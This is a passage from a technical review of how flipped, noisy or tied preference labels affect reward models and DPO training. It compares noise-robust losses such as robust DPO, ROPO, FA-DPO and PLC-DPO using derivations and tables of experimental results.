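Calling accuracy "nearly unchanged" would understate the loss, because a reward model that guesses is right half the time. A model with a peak accuracy of 60% could keep 83% of that peak by guessing. If the peak is 70%, keeping 90% of it means an accuracy of 63%, and the lead over guessing falls from 20 points to 13. Keeping 78.9% means an accuracy of about 55%, or about 5 points above chance.

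Errors in the held-out labels can also make the decline look smaller. If a fifth of those labels are wrong, a true fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% appears as a fall from 74% to 68%.

On RewardBench, the models' scores for chat and safety changed little until 40% of the labels were flipped. Most of the models scored too low on the harder chat questions and on reasoning for any effect of the flipped labels to be visible.

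### Why accuracy holds up and then collapses

The range of noise rates better explains the apparent conflict. Shen and colleagues' table stops at 30%, and below that rate Gao and colleagues also found moderate losses. The type of noise can't explain the conflict, because both groups flipped labels at random.

Shen and colleagues explain the stable accuracy by the reward models' confidence. As they flipped more labels, the probability that a model gave to the chosen answer moved towards 50%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this change, because a prediction counts as correct whether the probability is 55% or 95%.

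The smaller probabilities were sometimes better calibrated. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the average gap between its predicted probabilities and how often it was right fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. But a model that predicted 50% every time would have no gap on this measure, so the improvement doesn't make flipped labels useful.

Shrinking confidence can also explain the collapse near 50%. Suppose that without flips, 90% of labels favour the better answer on a clear pair and 60% do on a close pair. Suppose also that the reward model in effect takes a majority vote of 100 labels, mostly from similar pairs elsewhere in the data.

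| Labels flipped | Clear pair: labels for the better answer | Chance that the vote is right | Close pair: labels for the better answer | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 100% | 60% | 98% |
| 20% | 74% | 100% | 56% | 89% |
| 30% | 66% | 100% | 54% | 79% |
| 40% | 58% | 95% | 52% | 66% |
| 45% | 54% | 79% | 51% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the clear pair, the first 30 points of noise have almost no effect, while the last ten cause a 45-point drop. The majority shrinks steadily as noise increases, but this matters only once the majority is small enough for chance to overturn. The same mechanism therefore produces both the long plateau and the steep drop, and a study's conclusion depends on which part of the curve it emphasizes. With more labels per comparison, the plateau would extend closer to 50% noise.

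### From scores to written answers

The policy, the model that writes the answers, might still lose more quality than the drop in the reward model's accuracy suggests. Suppose a system generates 16 answers and returns the one with the highest score. If true quality and scores are jointly normal, a reward model that ranks 75% of random pairs correctly raises quality by about 1.25 standard deviations. At 65% accuracy the gain is 0.80, so a 13% relative drop in accuracy reduces the gain by 36%.

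This apparent magnification comes mostly from how people report accuracy. Accuracy fell from 25 points above guessing to 15, so 60% of the lead remained, which is close to the share of the gain that remained. Real magnification would occur if the search favoured answers that the reward model overrates.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF and then optimized policies against them. The standard reward model predicted the original held-out labels better than models trained with suspect labels reversed or softened. But late in reinforcement learning, the policy trained against the standard model moved away from its starting point rapidly and erratically, while the policies trained against the corrected-label models moved away at a steady rate. GPT-4 also judged the latter policies' responses to harmful prompts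 to be better, with a smaller advantage on helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes a reward model's mistakes easier to exploit. They also relied on the errors already in the dataset instead of injecting flips. The experiment shows that accuracy on noisy held-out labels can be a poor predictor of a policy's behaviour, but it doesn't explain the result from Gao and colleagues, who used DPO and so had no separate reward model to exploit.

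### Redundant data

In a redundant dataset, many pairs carry the same information, so correct labels should outweigh flipped ones more easily. Shen and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this. Flipping 30% of labels leaves 40% of the signal, so on close pairs, finding the right direction with the same certainty takes $1/0.4^2$, or 6.25, times as many labels. The flips should therefore do about as much harm as discarding 84% of the data.

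This works well for SafeRLHF. Each doubling of that dataset improved accuracy by 2.4–4.7% on average, depending on the model, so dividing its size by 6.25 should lower accuracy by about 6–12%. The actual drops were 6–15%.

Redundancy is a poor predictor of how much flipped labels reduce accuracy for HH-RLHF. Between 10% and 25% of that dataset was enough to reach over 95% of the full accuracy, so the flips should have reduced accuracy by about 5%, but they reduced it by between 7% and 21%. HH-RLHF is more redundant than SafeRLHF, which needed at least half its data to reach the same level, yet the flips reduced accuracy more for HH-RLHF on three of the four models. The exception was Llama 2 chat, whose developers had already used part of HH-RLHF to train it.

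Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF has more errors to begin with, because confidence fell faster there than on most of the other datasets. But confidence also fell quickly on LMSYS, where the models kept at least 92% of their accuracy. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so some of the difference between datasets may be chance.

### Labels that reward models reject

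Random flips make every label equally likely to be wrong, but in a real dataset some labels look much less plausible than others. Wang and colleagues studied what happens when a reward model trains only on the less plausible ones. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the models' score differences between the chosen and rejected answers and called the result the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher in those pairs, even though they had trained on the labels.

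The researchers then sorted the training pairs by preference strength, divided them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. They also had GPT-4 relabel the held-out pairs, in groups of 500, to see how often its labels matched the original ones.

| Preference strength | Reward model trained on such pairs alone | GPT-4's agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest (bottom 20% of pairs) | Worse than guessing | 16.4% in the weakest group |
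| Near zero (next 20%) | About the same as guessing | 54.4% near zero |
| Clearly positive (the rest) | Much better than guessing | 95.6% in the strongest group |

When the researchers reversed the labels on the weakest fifth of pairs, training on those pairs produced a better reward model. The original labels therefore weren't random, since reversing random labels would give a model nothing to learn from.

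As in Xu and colleagues' relabelling, a label that reward models reject may reflect a minority taste rather than an error. A model trained only on such labels will naturally also contradict most held-out labels. GPT-4's low agreement is better evidence of error because GPT-4 was not used to sort the labels, although its judgments may also reflect the majority's tastes.

Pairs with an average score difference near zero are a different problem. In one such pair, with a difference of 0.0027, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. Each answer contains a question, one about the kind of running the user wants to do and the other about the kind of program they want. An annotator would probably have marked the two answers as equal if there had been a '=' button.

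### A guarantee for noisy preference training

Shen and colleagues observed a plateau, and a later theorem gives conditions that would guarantee one. The theorem appears in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), which covers DPO and two related methods that replace DPO's loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ with $(m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$ or $\max(0, 1-m)$.

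The theorem assumes two types of prompt. For one type, a certain one-token response is the right answer, and for the other, the preference is reversed. The model represents each prompt as a list of $d$ numbers, its embedding, and the embeddings of each type cluster around their own direction. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are, and $2\phi$ is the angle between their directions. Training uses $N$ prompts, split equally between the two types, with each label flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon$. Training stops early, before the model's decision boundary has moved far from its initial direction.

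If the clusters are far enough apart and

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - O\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

then, with probability at least $1 - 4/N - 8/(N^2d^2)$, the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most

$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant. The noise rate appears only in the first formula. Up to that limit, more noise doesn't weaken the guarantee, and with more data the limit moves closer to 50%. For data that is harder to separate, the number of labels required grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. That is 6.25 times as many at 30% noise and 25 times as many at 40%, in line with the earlier calculation.

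The same guarantee covers labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model with adjustable randomness. The theorem converts that randomness into an equivalent flip rate, and the conversion error becomes negligible for large embeddings.

However, the formal conditions are demanding. One requires $\cos\phi$ to be below 1/5, which puts the two directions more than 157° apart. This makes $\tan\phi$ greater than $\sqrt{24}$, while another condition limits $\tan\phi$ to at most $\sqrt{\log N}$. Meeting both conditions requires more than 26 billion labels. The paper's measurements are also far from the required angle. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the embeddings had an average length of about 140, and the two groups' means were 18 apart in the better-separated dataset. If both figures use the same scale, the angle is roughly 8°.

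These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, and the experiments suggest that the pattern holds more widely. The researchers trained the Llama model to recognize statements that fit a described behaviour, with up to half of the labels flipped. It took more flipped labels to lower accuracy for "willingness to make acausal trades", whose two groups of embeddings were 18.3 apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", whose groups were 5.1 apart. An instruction-tuned version separated the groups more widely and resisted noise better, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both counts. The effect of noise in a dataset therefore also depends on the model trained on it.

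The theorem's second result doesn't require well-separated clusters. Reversing every label reverses all the model's predictions, so the expected error rates at noise rates $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ add up to 1. The expected error at 50% noise is therefore one half, and the curve of expected error against noise rate is approximately straight near that point. This is consistent with the steady decline at the end of the majority-vote example. Like Shen and colleagues' study, the theorem concerns how often a model ranks a pair correctly, not the quality of the answers it writes.

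### Noise and the amount of data

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, measured the quality of answers. The researchers treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true ones and used the model to label pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model chose the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192, and the large model scored that answer.

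The study's theory predicts that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ limits how far the system can move from its original answers. When $K$ is large enough, the improvement grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. To test this under noise, the researchers drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which made 33.6% of them differ from the noiseless labels. That rate doesn't require unusually careless annotators, since by interpolation in Gao and colleagues' settings, the plain Bradley–Terry formula would make about 21% of their TL;DR labels and 29% of their Anthropic labels wrong.

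| Reward model | Variation explained by the predicted curve, noiseless labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 98.9% | 96.3% |

The trend held, but the researchers fitted a new starting level and slope in each case, so noise could have lowered the reward at every dataset size without worsening the fit. With noisy labels, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted the smaller model slightly better, at 95.4%, so the exact form of the growth remains uncertain.

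Slow growth of this kind helps explain why moderate noise does so little harm. If flipping 30% of labels at random is equivalent to dividing the amount of data by 6.25, then 300,000 noisy comparisons are as useful as 48,000 clean ones. On the predicted curve, going from 600 to 48,000 comparisons gives about three quarters of the improvement from going from 600 to 300,000.

The study's results don't rule out that optimization magnifies errors. For each reward model, the researchers reported the number of candidate answers that gave the highest true reward, which leaves out any damage from considering more candidates. A developer without the true scores could easily consider too many.

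### Missing tests of "no preference" labels

None of these five studies corrupted '=' labels. Gao and colleagues left ties out because people who compare texts usually can't choose them. Shen and colleagues removed the ties from LMSYS, and the scaling study broke exact ties at random. Wang and colleagues used HH-RLHF's forced choices, and the 2026 theorem allows only two labels. Their results therefore cover only reversals, while Ye and colleagues' question-answering experiment also included erasures and false preferences.

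Labels on Wang and colleagues' near-zero pairs are close to coin flips, so they give some idea of what false preferences would do. A reward model trained only on these pairs learned almost nothing. Such pairs may do more harm when mixed with clear ones, as Chen and colleagues found when they added near-ties with forced winners to DPO training. A direct test would start from labels that include '=', turn a known share of the ties into directional labels, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the same number of reversed labels.

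## Training losses that correct for wrong labels

A developer who knows roughly how often labels are wrong can adjust the training loss to account for the errors without knowing which labels are wrong. The simplest methods assume one error rate for the whole dataset. Later methods use the model's own scores to estimate which labels are wrong.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every recorded preference as slightly uncertain. Let $L(w,l)$ be the ordinary loss when the label names $w$ as the winner and $l$ as the loser. With an assumed flip rate $\varepsilon$, the smoothed loss is

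$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in 2023, and Wang and colleagues used the same loss for reward models. If the recorded winner's score is higher by $m$, the label pushes the two scores apart with strength $\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the push falls to zero when $m$ is about 2.2 and reverses above that, so no single label can drive the scores far apart.

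Smoothing limits overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the flips. Suppose 90% of people prefer the short answer about sleep and 30% of labels flip. The recorded share falls to 66%. Smoothing at the same rate then lowers the learned share to 56%, because it shrinks the preference a second time. The short answer still ranks first, but the learned share is now even further from the true 90%.

### The robust loss

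Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the plus sign to a minus and rescaled the result:

$$\hat{L}(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This loss is unbiased: averaged over the random flips, it equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. To see why, let $A$ be the ordinary loss for the correct order and $B$ the loss for the reverse. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average numerator is

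$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A\big]$$

$$= \big[(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\big]A = (1-2\varepsilon)A$$

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $A$.

The average is right, but individual losses vary more. A correct label and a reversed one give values that differ by $(B-A)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(A-B)^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

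For the Bradley–Terry loss, $B - A$ is simply the lead of the better answer.

| Flip rate | Weight on the recorded order | Weight on the reverse order | Standard deviation of the loss at a lead of 1 | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.4 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.7 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.1 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 3.00 | −2.00 | 2.4 | 25 times |
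| 45% | 5.50 | −4.50 | 5.0 | 100 times |

Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the variance bounded and doesn't change which model is best. But it also shrinks the difference in loss between good and bad models, so the developer gains nothing. The last column of the table comes from their performance guarantee, which covers models whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features and requires the starting model's answers to cover those features well.

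For the Bradley–Terry loss, the formula simplifies to

$$\hat{L} = L(w,l) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

The correction thus adds a constant push towards the recorded winner, with a strength of 0.75 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. A reversed label produces the same push in the wrong direction, so the method relies on correct labels being more numerous. If a pair has only one label, nothing opposes the push, and a flexible network can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap, even if that label is wrong. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so the correction depends on averaging over similar pairs.

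Chowdhury and colleagues tested the robust loss on film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. They scored new reviews from 0 to 1 by how positive they were. DPO averaged 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with noisy ones. With noisy labels, smoothing lowered the DPO average to 0.83, while the robust loss raised it to 0.99. When the researchers trained a reward model and used reinforcement learning, the noisy averages were 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss. This was an easy test for the correction, because the flips were random, the researchers knew the rate, and they had removed the close pairs.

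### A correction for three labels

The same idea works for three labels: '>', '=' and '<'. Chowdhury and colleagues give a corrected loss for noisy rankings of several answers but don't apply it to ties. The three-label loss follows from the symmetric transition matrix by a short derivation.

Let $\ell(k)$ be the loss the developer would use for label $k$, and let $S = \ell(>) + \ell(=) + \ell(<)$. If the true label is $t$, the average loss on the recorded label $z$ is

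$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(z)] = \left(1 - \tfrac{3\eta}{2}\right)\ell(t) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,S$$

Solving for $\ell(t)$ gives the corrected loss:

$$\hat{\ell}(z) = \frac{\ell(z) - \frac{\eta}{2}\,S}{1 - \frac{3\eta}{2}}$$

This matches the ranking formula in *Provably Robust DPO* when there are three possible rankings. It works with any three losses, including those from the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models.

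Suppose the developer discards ties, so that $\ell(=) = 0$, and $\eta$ is 0.3. The corrected losses are

$$\hat{\ell}(>) \approx 1.55\,\ell(>) - 0.27\,\ell(<), \qquad \hat{\ell}(=) \approx -0.27\,\big[\ell(>) + \ell(<)\big]$$

The loss for '<' mirrors the one for '>'. A recorded '=' now affects training, although the developer wanted ties to have no effect, because noise turns 15% of true ties into '>' and another 15% into '<'. These false preferences favour neither answer on average, but together they pull the two scores closer. After correction, they add $0.19[\ell(>) + \ell(<)]$ per true tie. The 70% of true ties that are still recorded as '=' contribute $-0.19[\ell(>) + \ell(<)]$, which cancels this exactly. If the developer dropped the recorded '=' labels, the pull from the false preferences would remain.

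The cancellation works only on average. The sum $\ell(>) + \ell(<)$ is lowest when the two scores are equal, so a negative weight on it widens any existing gap between them. On a pair whose only label is '=', training could lower the loss indefinitely by widening that gap.

Counting '=' as half a label in each direction avoids this problem. The loss for '=' is then $S/3$, so the correction leaves it unchanged. The corrected loss for '>' becomes $1.41\,\ell(>) - 0.41\,\ell(<)$, which is the robust loss for two labels with $\varepsilon = 3\eta/4$. A developer could therefore keep the ordinary half-label loss for ties and apply robust DPO to the directional labels with $\varepsilon = 0.225$. This shortcut requires symmetric corruption. If people avoid the '=' button, the developer needs the transition matrix.

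### When the assumed rate is wrong

Developers rarely know the noise rate, and agreement between annotators is an unreliable guide to it. With two labels, if a share $q$ of the recorded labels favours the first answer and the developer assumes a flip rate $\varepsilon'$, the robust loss settles at a preference of

$$\frac{q - \varepsilon'}{1 - 2\varepsilon'}$$

The table shows the result when the true flip rate is 20%.

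| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference, true value 90% | Learned preference, true value 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 56% |
| 10% | 80% | 57.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 60% |
| 25% | 98% | 62% |
| 30% | no limit: the gap keeps growing | 65% |

Assuming too low a rate of wrong labels corrects only part of the damage, but is still better than no correction. Assuming too high a rate makes the model overconfident, and on clear pairs the formula's target probability exceeds 100%. With three labels, an underestimate likewise pulls the scores together and an overestimate pushes them apart. Given enough data, any assumed rate below one half leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Liang and colleagues' objection that robust DPO tolerates noise only if the assumed rate is exactly right therefore applies only to the strength of the preference.

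The true rate of flipped labels in Anthropic's conversations is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. This search is reasonable because random flips in the held-out labels shrink the differences in accuracy between models but don't change their ranking on average. It can fail if annotators share a bias, because a model that learns the bias also scores well. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the improvement in win rate over the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, was 51% with the robust loss, 46% with DPO and 39% with smoothing.

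### Symmetric losses

Nishimori and colleagues avoid the need to know the rate by choosing a symmetric loss, for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is a constant $K$. The robust correction then becomes

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,[K - \ell(m)]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{\ell(m) - \varepsilon K}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is the original loss, rescaled and shifted by a constant, so the developer can omit the correction whenever the flip rate is below one half.

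One symmetric loss is the sigmoid loss, $\sigma(-m)$. Its gradient with respect to $m$ has size $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is largest when the scores are equal ($m = 0$) and shrinks as they move apart in either direction. A reversed label therefore has little effect on a pair that the model already ranks confidently, but a correct label does just as little to fix a confident mistake.

The sigmoid loss also discards information about how strong a preference is. Whether 51% or 99% of people prefer an answer, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is infinite. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if the reward ranks all answers correctly, the resulting language model still has a higher average true reward than the reference model, but the theorem doesn't say how much higher. If the reward model gives a slight preference the same score gap as an overwhelming one, training may change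 the language model a lot for little benefit.

SymPO replaces the logistic loss in DPO with a symmetric loss. It leaves out ties. When the winner of a tied pair is chosen at random, the average push on the two scores is zero under a symmetric loss, but a single forced label can still separate them, and there is no '=' label to bring them back together.

### Filtering in ROPO

ROPO, Liang and colleagues' method, combines the sigmoid loss with DPO and discards suspicious pairs during training. Its loss is

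$$L_{ROPO} = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\,\big[-\log\sigma(m) + \alpha\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 14, so the sigmoid term has 14 times the weight of the DPO term. The small DPO term keeps some information about the strength of preferences.

After each round of training, the method drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. The model then writes new answers to the prompts from those pairs, and the method pairs each new answer with an original one, always labelling the original as better. For each prompt, it adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.

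Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss can't separate right labels from wrong ones early enough. Suppose 30% of labels flip and the true preference on two pairs is 60%. DPO reliably gives the correctly labeled pair a lower loss than the flipped pair only once the model's preference probabilities are within 4 percentage points of their final values. With the sigmoid term, being within 50 points is enough. In a test on the TL;DR summaries, 60% of the pairs with the highest ROPO loss had labels the researchers had flipped, compared with 34% of the pairs with the highest DPO loss.

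The main experiments used two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. Averaged over the six combinations, the win rates were:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.3% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| Label smoothing | 59.9% | 55.9% | 52.6% |
| Robust DPO | 63.4% | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| ROPO | 74.9% | 74.1% | 73.0% |

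Robust DPO did slightly worse than DPO in all six combinations when no flips were added, and better in all six when 40% of the labels were flipped. This fits the theory, because the correction adds variance and so improves results only when enough labels are wrong.

ROPO lost only about 2 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, but it already led by almost 10 points with no added flips. Liang and colleagues take that initial lead as a sign that the original datasets contain many errors. Another explanation is that the pairs ROPO adds train the model to favor the dataset's answers over its own. On TL;DR, where ROPO's lead was largest, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones, so imitating those summaries would help.

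A breakdown for one model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers to varied instructions, shows how much each part contributes:

| Version | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 86.2% | 82.7% |
| Sigmoid term added | 89.2% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Filtering also added | 89.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% |
| New pairs also added (full ROPO) | 91.1% | 88.6% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method, but when 40% of the labels were flipped, changing the loss gained 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7. The method also drops a fifth of the pairs regardless of the true noise rate, which they acknowledge can remove too many pairs from a clean dataset and too few from a noisy one.

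### A flip probability for each pair

All these losses apply the same rule to every label, although annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, developed FA-DPO, which learns a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. If $p$ is the model's probability for the recorded winner, the loss is

$$L_{FA} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big]$$

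When $\varepsilon_x$ is the same for every pair, this is the kind of correction that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the average value of the corrected loss differs from the loss on clean labels. Training with it can still find the right preferences, because the average loss is lowest when the predicted share of recorded labels favoring each option matches the actual share, which happens at the true $p$.

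A small logistic regression, the flip model, estimates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, the probabilities the language model gives them, and their DPO scores. For each quantity, it uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them. Training first fits the flip model while the language model is still learning general patterns, before it memorizes wrong labels. Training then alternates between updating the flip model and the language model.

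The next table compares how strongly one label changes the model under each loss, assuming a 30% flip rate for losses that need one. A negative lead means the model ranks the two answers in the opposite order from the label. The pattern within each column matters more than the overall scale, which a developer can change by adjusting the learning rate.

| Lead of the recorded winner | DPO | Smoothing | Robust DPO | Sigmoid loss | ROPO | FA-DPO |
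|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.73 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

DPO and robust DPO make the largest updates when the label contradicts the model. The last three losses make smaller updates when the contradiction is strong, on the assumption that the label is probably wrong. FA-DPO can also cancel the update, when $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.5, or reverse it, when $\varepsilon_x$ is higher.

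The flip model and the preference model are hard to separate because they explain the same labels. The votes on one pair could come from a weak preference or from a stronger one with errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues prove that training finds the clean solution for the language model if the flip probabilities are right, and the right parameters for the flip model if the preference probabilities are right. Neither result shows that the two models will converge on the truth when both start out wrong.

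FA-DPO's features also limit which errors it can represent. The flip model uses the size of the length difference but not its direction, so $\varepsilon_x$ is the same whether the recorded winner is the longer or the shorter answer. If hasty annotators choose the longer answer, labels favoring it are more likely to be wrong, but the flip model can't represent that.

### Clean, flipped or tied

The methods so far assume that every pair has a winner. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, let a directional label be clean, flipped or really a tie. Their method estimates this from the DPO margin alone, so it needs no second model and takes about as much time as ordinary DPO. For each pair, it works as follows:

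1. It computes the recorded winner's lead, $m$.
2. It subtracts a running average of the margins in recent batches and divides by their running standard deviation. The result, $z$, measures how strongly the model agrees with this label compared with other labels.
3. It gives each state a score. Apart from a fixed starting value, the scores in the main experiments are $z/0.55$ for clean, $-z/0.55$ for flipped and $-|z|/1.15$ for tied. A softmax turns them into three weights that add up to 1.
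4. It mixes three losses in proportion to the weights: the ordinary DPO loss for clean, the DPO loss with the winner reversed for flipped, and $\log(1 + e^{|m|})$ for tied.
5. It blends the mixture with ordinary DPO. The mixture counts for more when one state has most of the weight, up to a maximum of 85%. During the first 7% of training, the method uses DPO alone.

Suppose the three states have equal starting values and a pair has $z = -1$. The weights are then 2% clean, 91% flipped and 6% tied. After blending at full strength, about 70% of the loss comes from the reversed label, 26% from the recorded one and 5% from the tie loss. At $z = 0$, each state has a weight of one third. Because no state outweighs the others, the pair gets the ordinary DPO loss.

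Because $z$ is relative, a pair can look flipped even when the model's ranking matches its label. If the average margin is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, a pair with a margin of 0.1 has $z = -1$. This may help explain why the method classifies so many pairs as flipped. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the flipped state had the largest weight for 26% of pairs when the researchers had flipped 5%, and for 50% when they had flipped 30%. Some of the additional pairs could have been mislabeled in the original data, since a reward model's rankings contradicted 23% of the original labels.

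The tie loss is also not entirely neutral. It equals the ordinary loss for a label that names the lower-scoring answer as the winner. It therefore pushes the scores exactly as the flipped loss does when the recorded winner scores higher, and exactly as the clean loss does when the recorded winner scores lower. This push is at least 0.5 whenever the scores differ, whereas the half-label loss's push shrinks to zero as the scores converge.

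### Tests with added flips and ties

Cho and colleagues flipped labels in UltraFeedback and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method. A reward model then judged each trained model's answers to the 80 Vicuna benchmark questions against those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. RE-PO, another method from 2026, weights each label as right or reversed but has no state for ties.

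| Labels flipped | RE-PO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.9% | 55.6% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 48.1% | 55.0% | 65.6% |
| 20% | 40.6% | 65.0% | 71.3% |
| 30% | 38.75% | 56.88% | 61.88% |

With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO amounts to four questions out of 80, and each win rate has a margin of error of about 11 points. Both methods scored higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, which is more likely due to chance than to a benefit of noise.

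The methods' results were closer on two other datasets, with a 7-billion-parameter model and three benchmarks. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same flipped labels, and ROPO won 69.3% and 68.7%. With no added flips, PLC-DPO won 50.0% and 50.9%, so it made little or no difference on those datasets.

For ties, the researchers replaced up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores in the dataset, and picked the winner at random. Every replacement was therefore a false preference. They compared each method with DPO trained on the same data and averaged the results over three benchmarks:

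| False preferences added | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8% | 58.3% |
| 5% | 45.1% | 60.7% |
| 10% | 44.9% | 59.7% |
| 20% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 68.5% |

PLC-DPO's growing advantage shows that false preferences harmed it less than they harmed DPO. The tie state may not be the reason, because PLC-DPO and RE-PO differ in other ways and PLC-DPO was already well ahead with no false preferences. Training PLC-DPO on the same data without the tie state would show whether the tie state was responsible.

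The tie state seems to have done little, judging by its weights. When Cho and colleagues applied a model trained on the original data to the set with 30% false preferences, the average tie weight was 9.4% on the added pairs and 8.4% on the others. The flipped weight differed more, at 19.4% on the added pairs and 12.7% on the others. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, the average tie weight was 8.1% when annotators were unanimous, 9.0% when they disagreed and 10.0% when "tie" was the most common answer. These averages are in the expected order, but the differences are too small to change training much.

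Cho and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time, using the 1.5-billion-parameter model and no added errors:

| Version | Average win rate against DPO |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 59.0% |
| Without the tie state | 57.6% |
| Without the flipped state | 51.6% |
| Without the running average and standard deviation | 57.5% |
| Without the initial DPO phase and the confidence weighting | 48.9% |

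Removing the tie state from PLC-DPO lowered the average by 1.4 points, and removing the flipped state lowered it by 7.4. The averages cover four of the seven benchmarks, which the researchers chose because the full method showed the clearest pattern there. With the same model, full PLC-DPO lost to DPO on two of the other three, with win rates of 42.5% and 45.8%.

### Can the model confirm its own mistakes?

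PLC-DPO detects wrong labels using the margins of the same model it is training on those labels. If the model wrongly prefers the plan about sleep, a correct label for the short answer will look flipped. The method may then reverse the label and strengthen the mistake. Ordinary DPO instead gives the most weight to labels that contradict the model.

When Cho and colleagues flipped 20% of labels at random, the flipped weight averaged 47% on the flipped labels and 20% on the others. In a randomly chosen pair with one label from each group, the flipped label had the higher flipped weight 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Lengthening the initial DPO phase from 7% to 30% of training left the 73% figure almost unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. The first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction, so early guesses had little direct effect.

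On held-out pairs, labels with a higher flipped weight were more likely to contradict a reward model that was not used in training. That model comes from the same Skywork series as the judge in the main experiments, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

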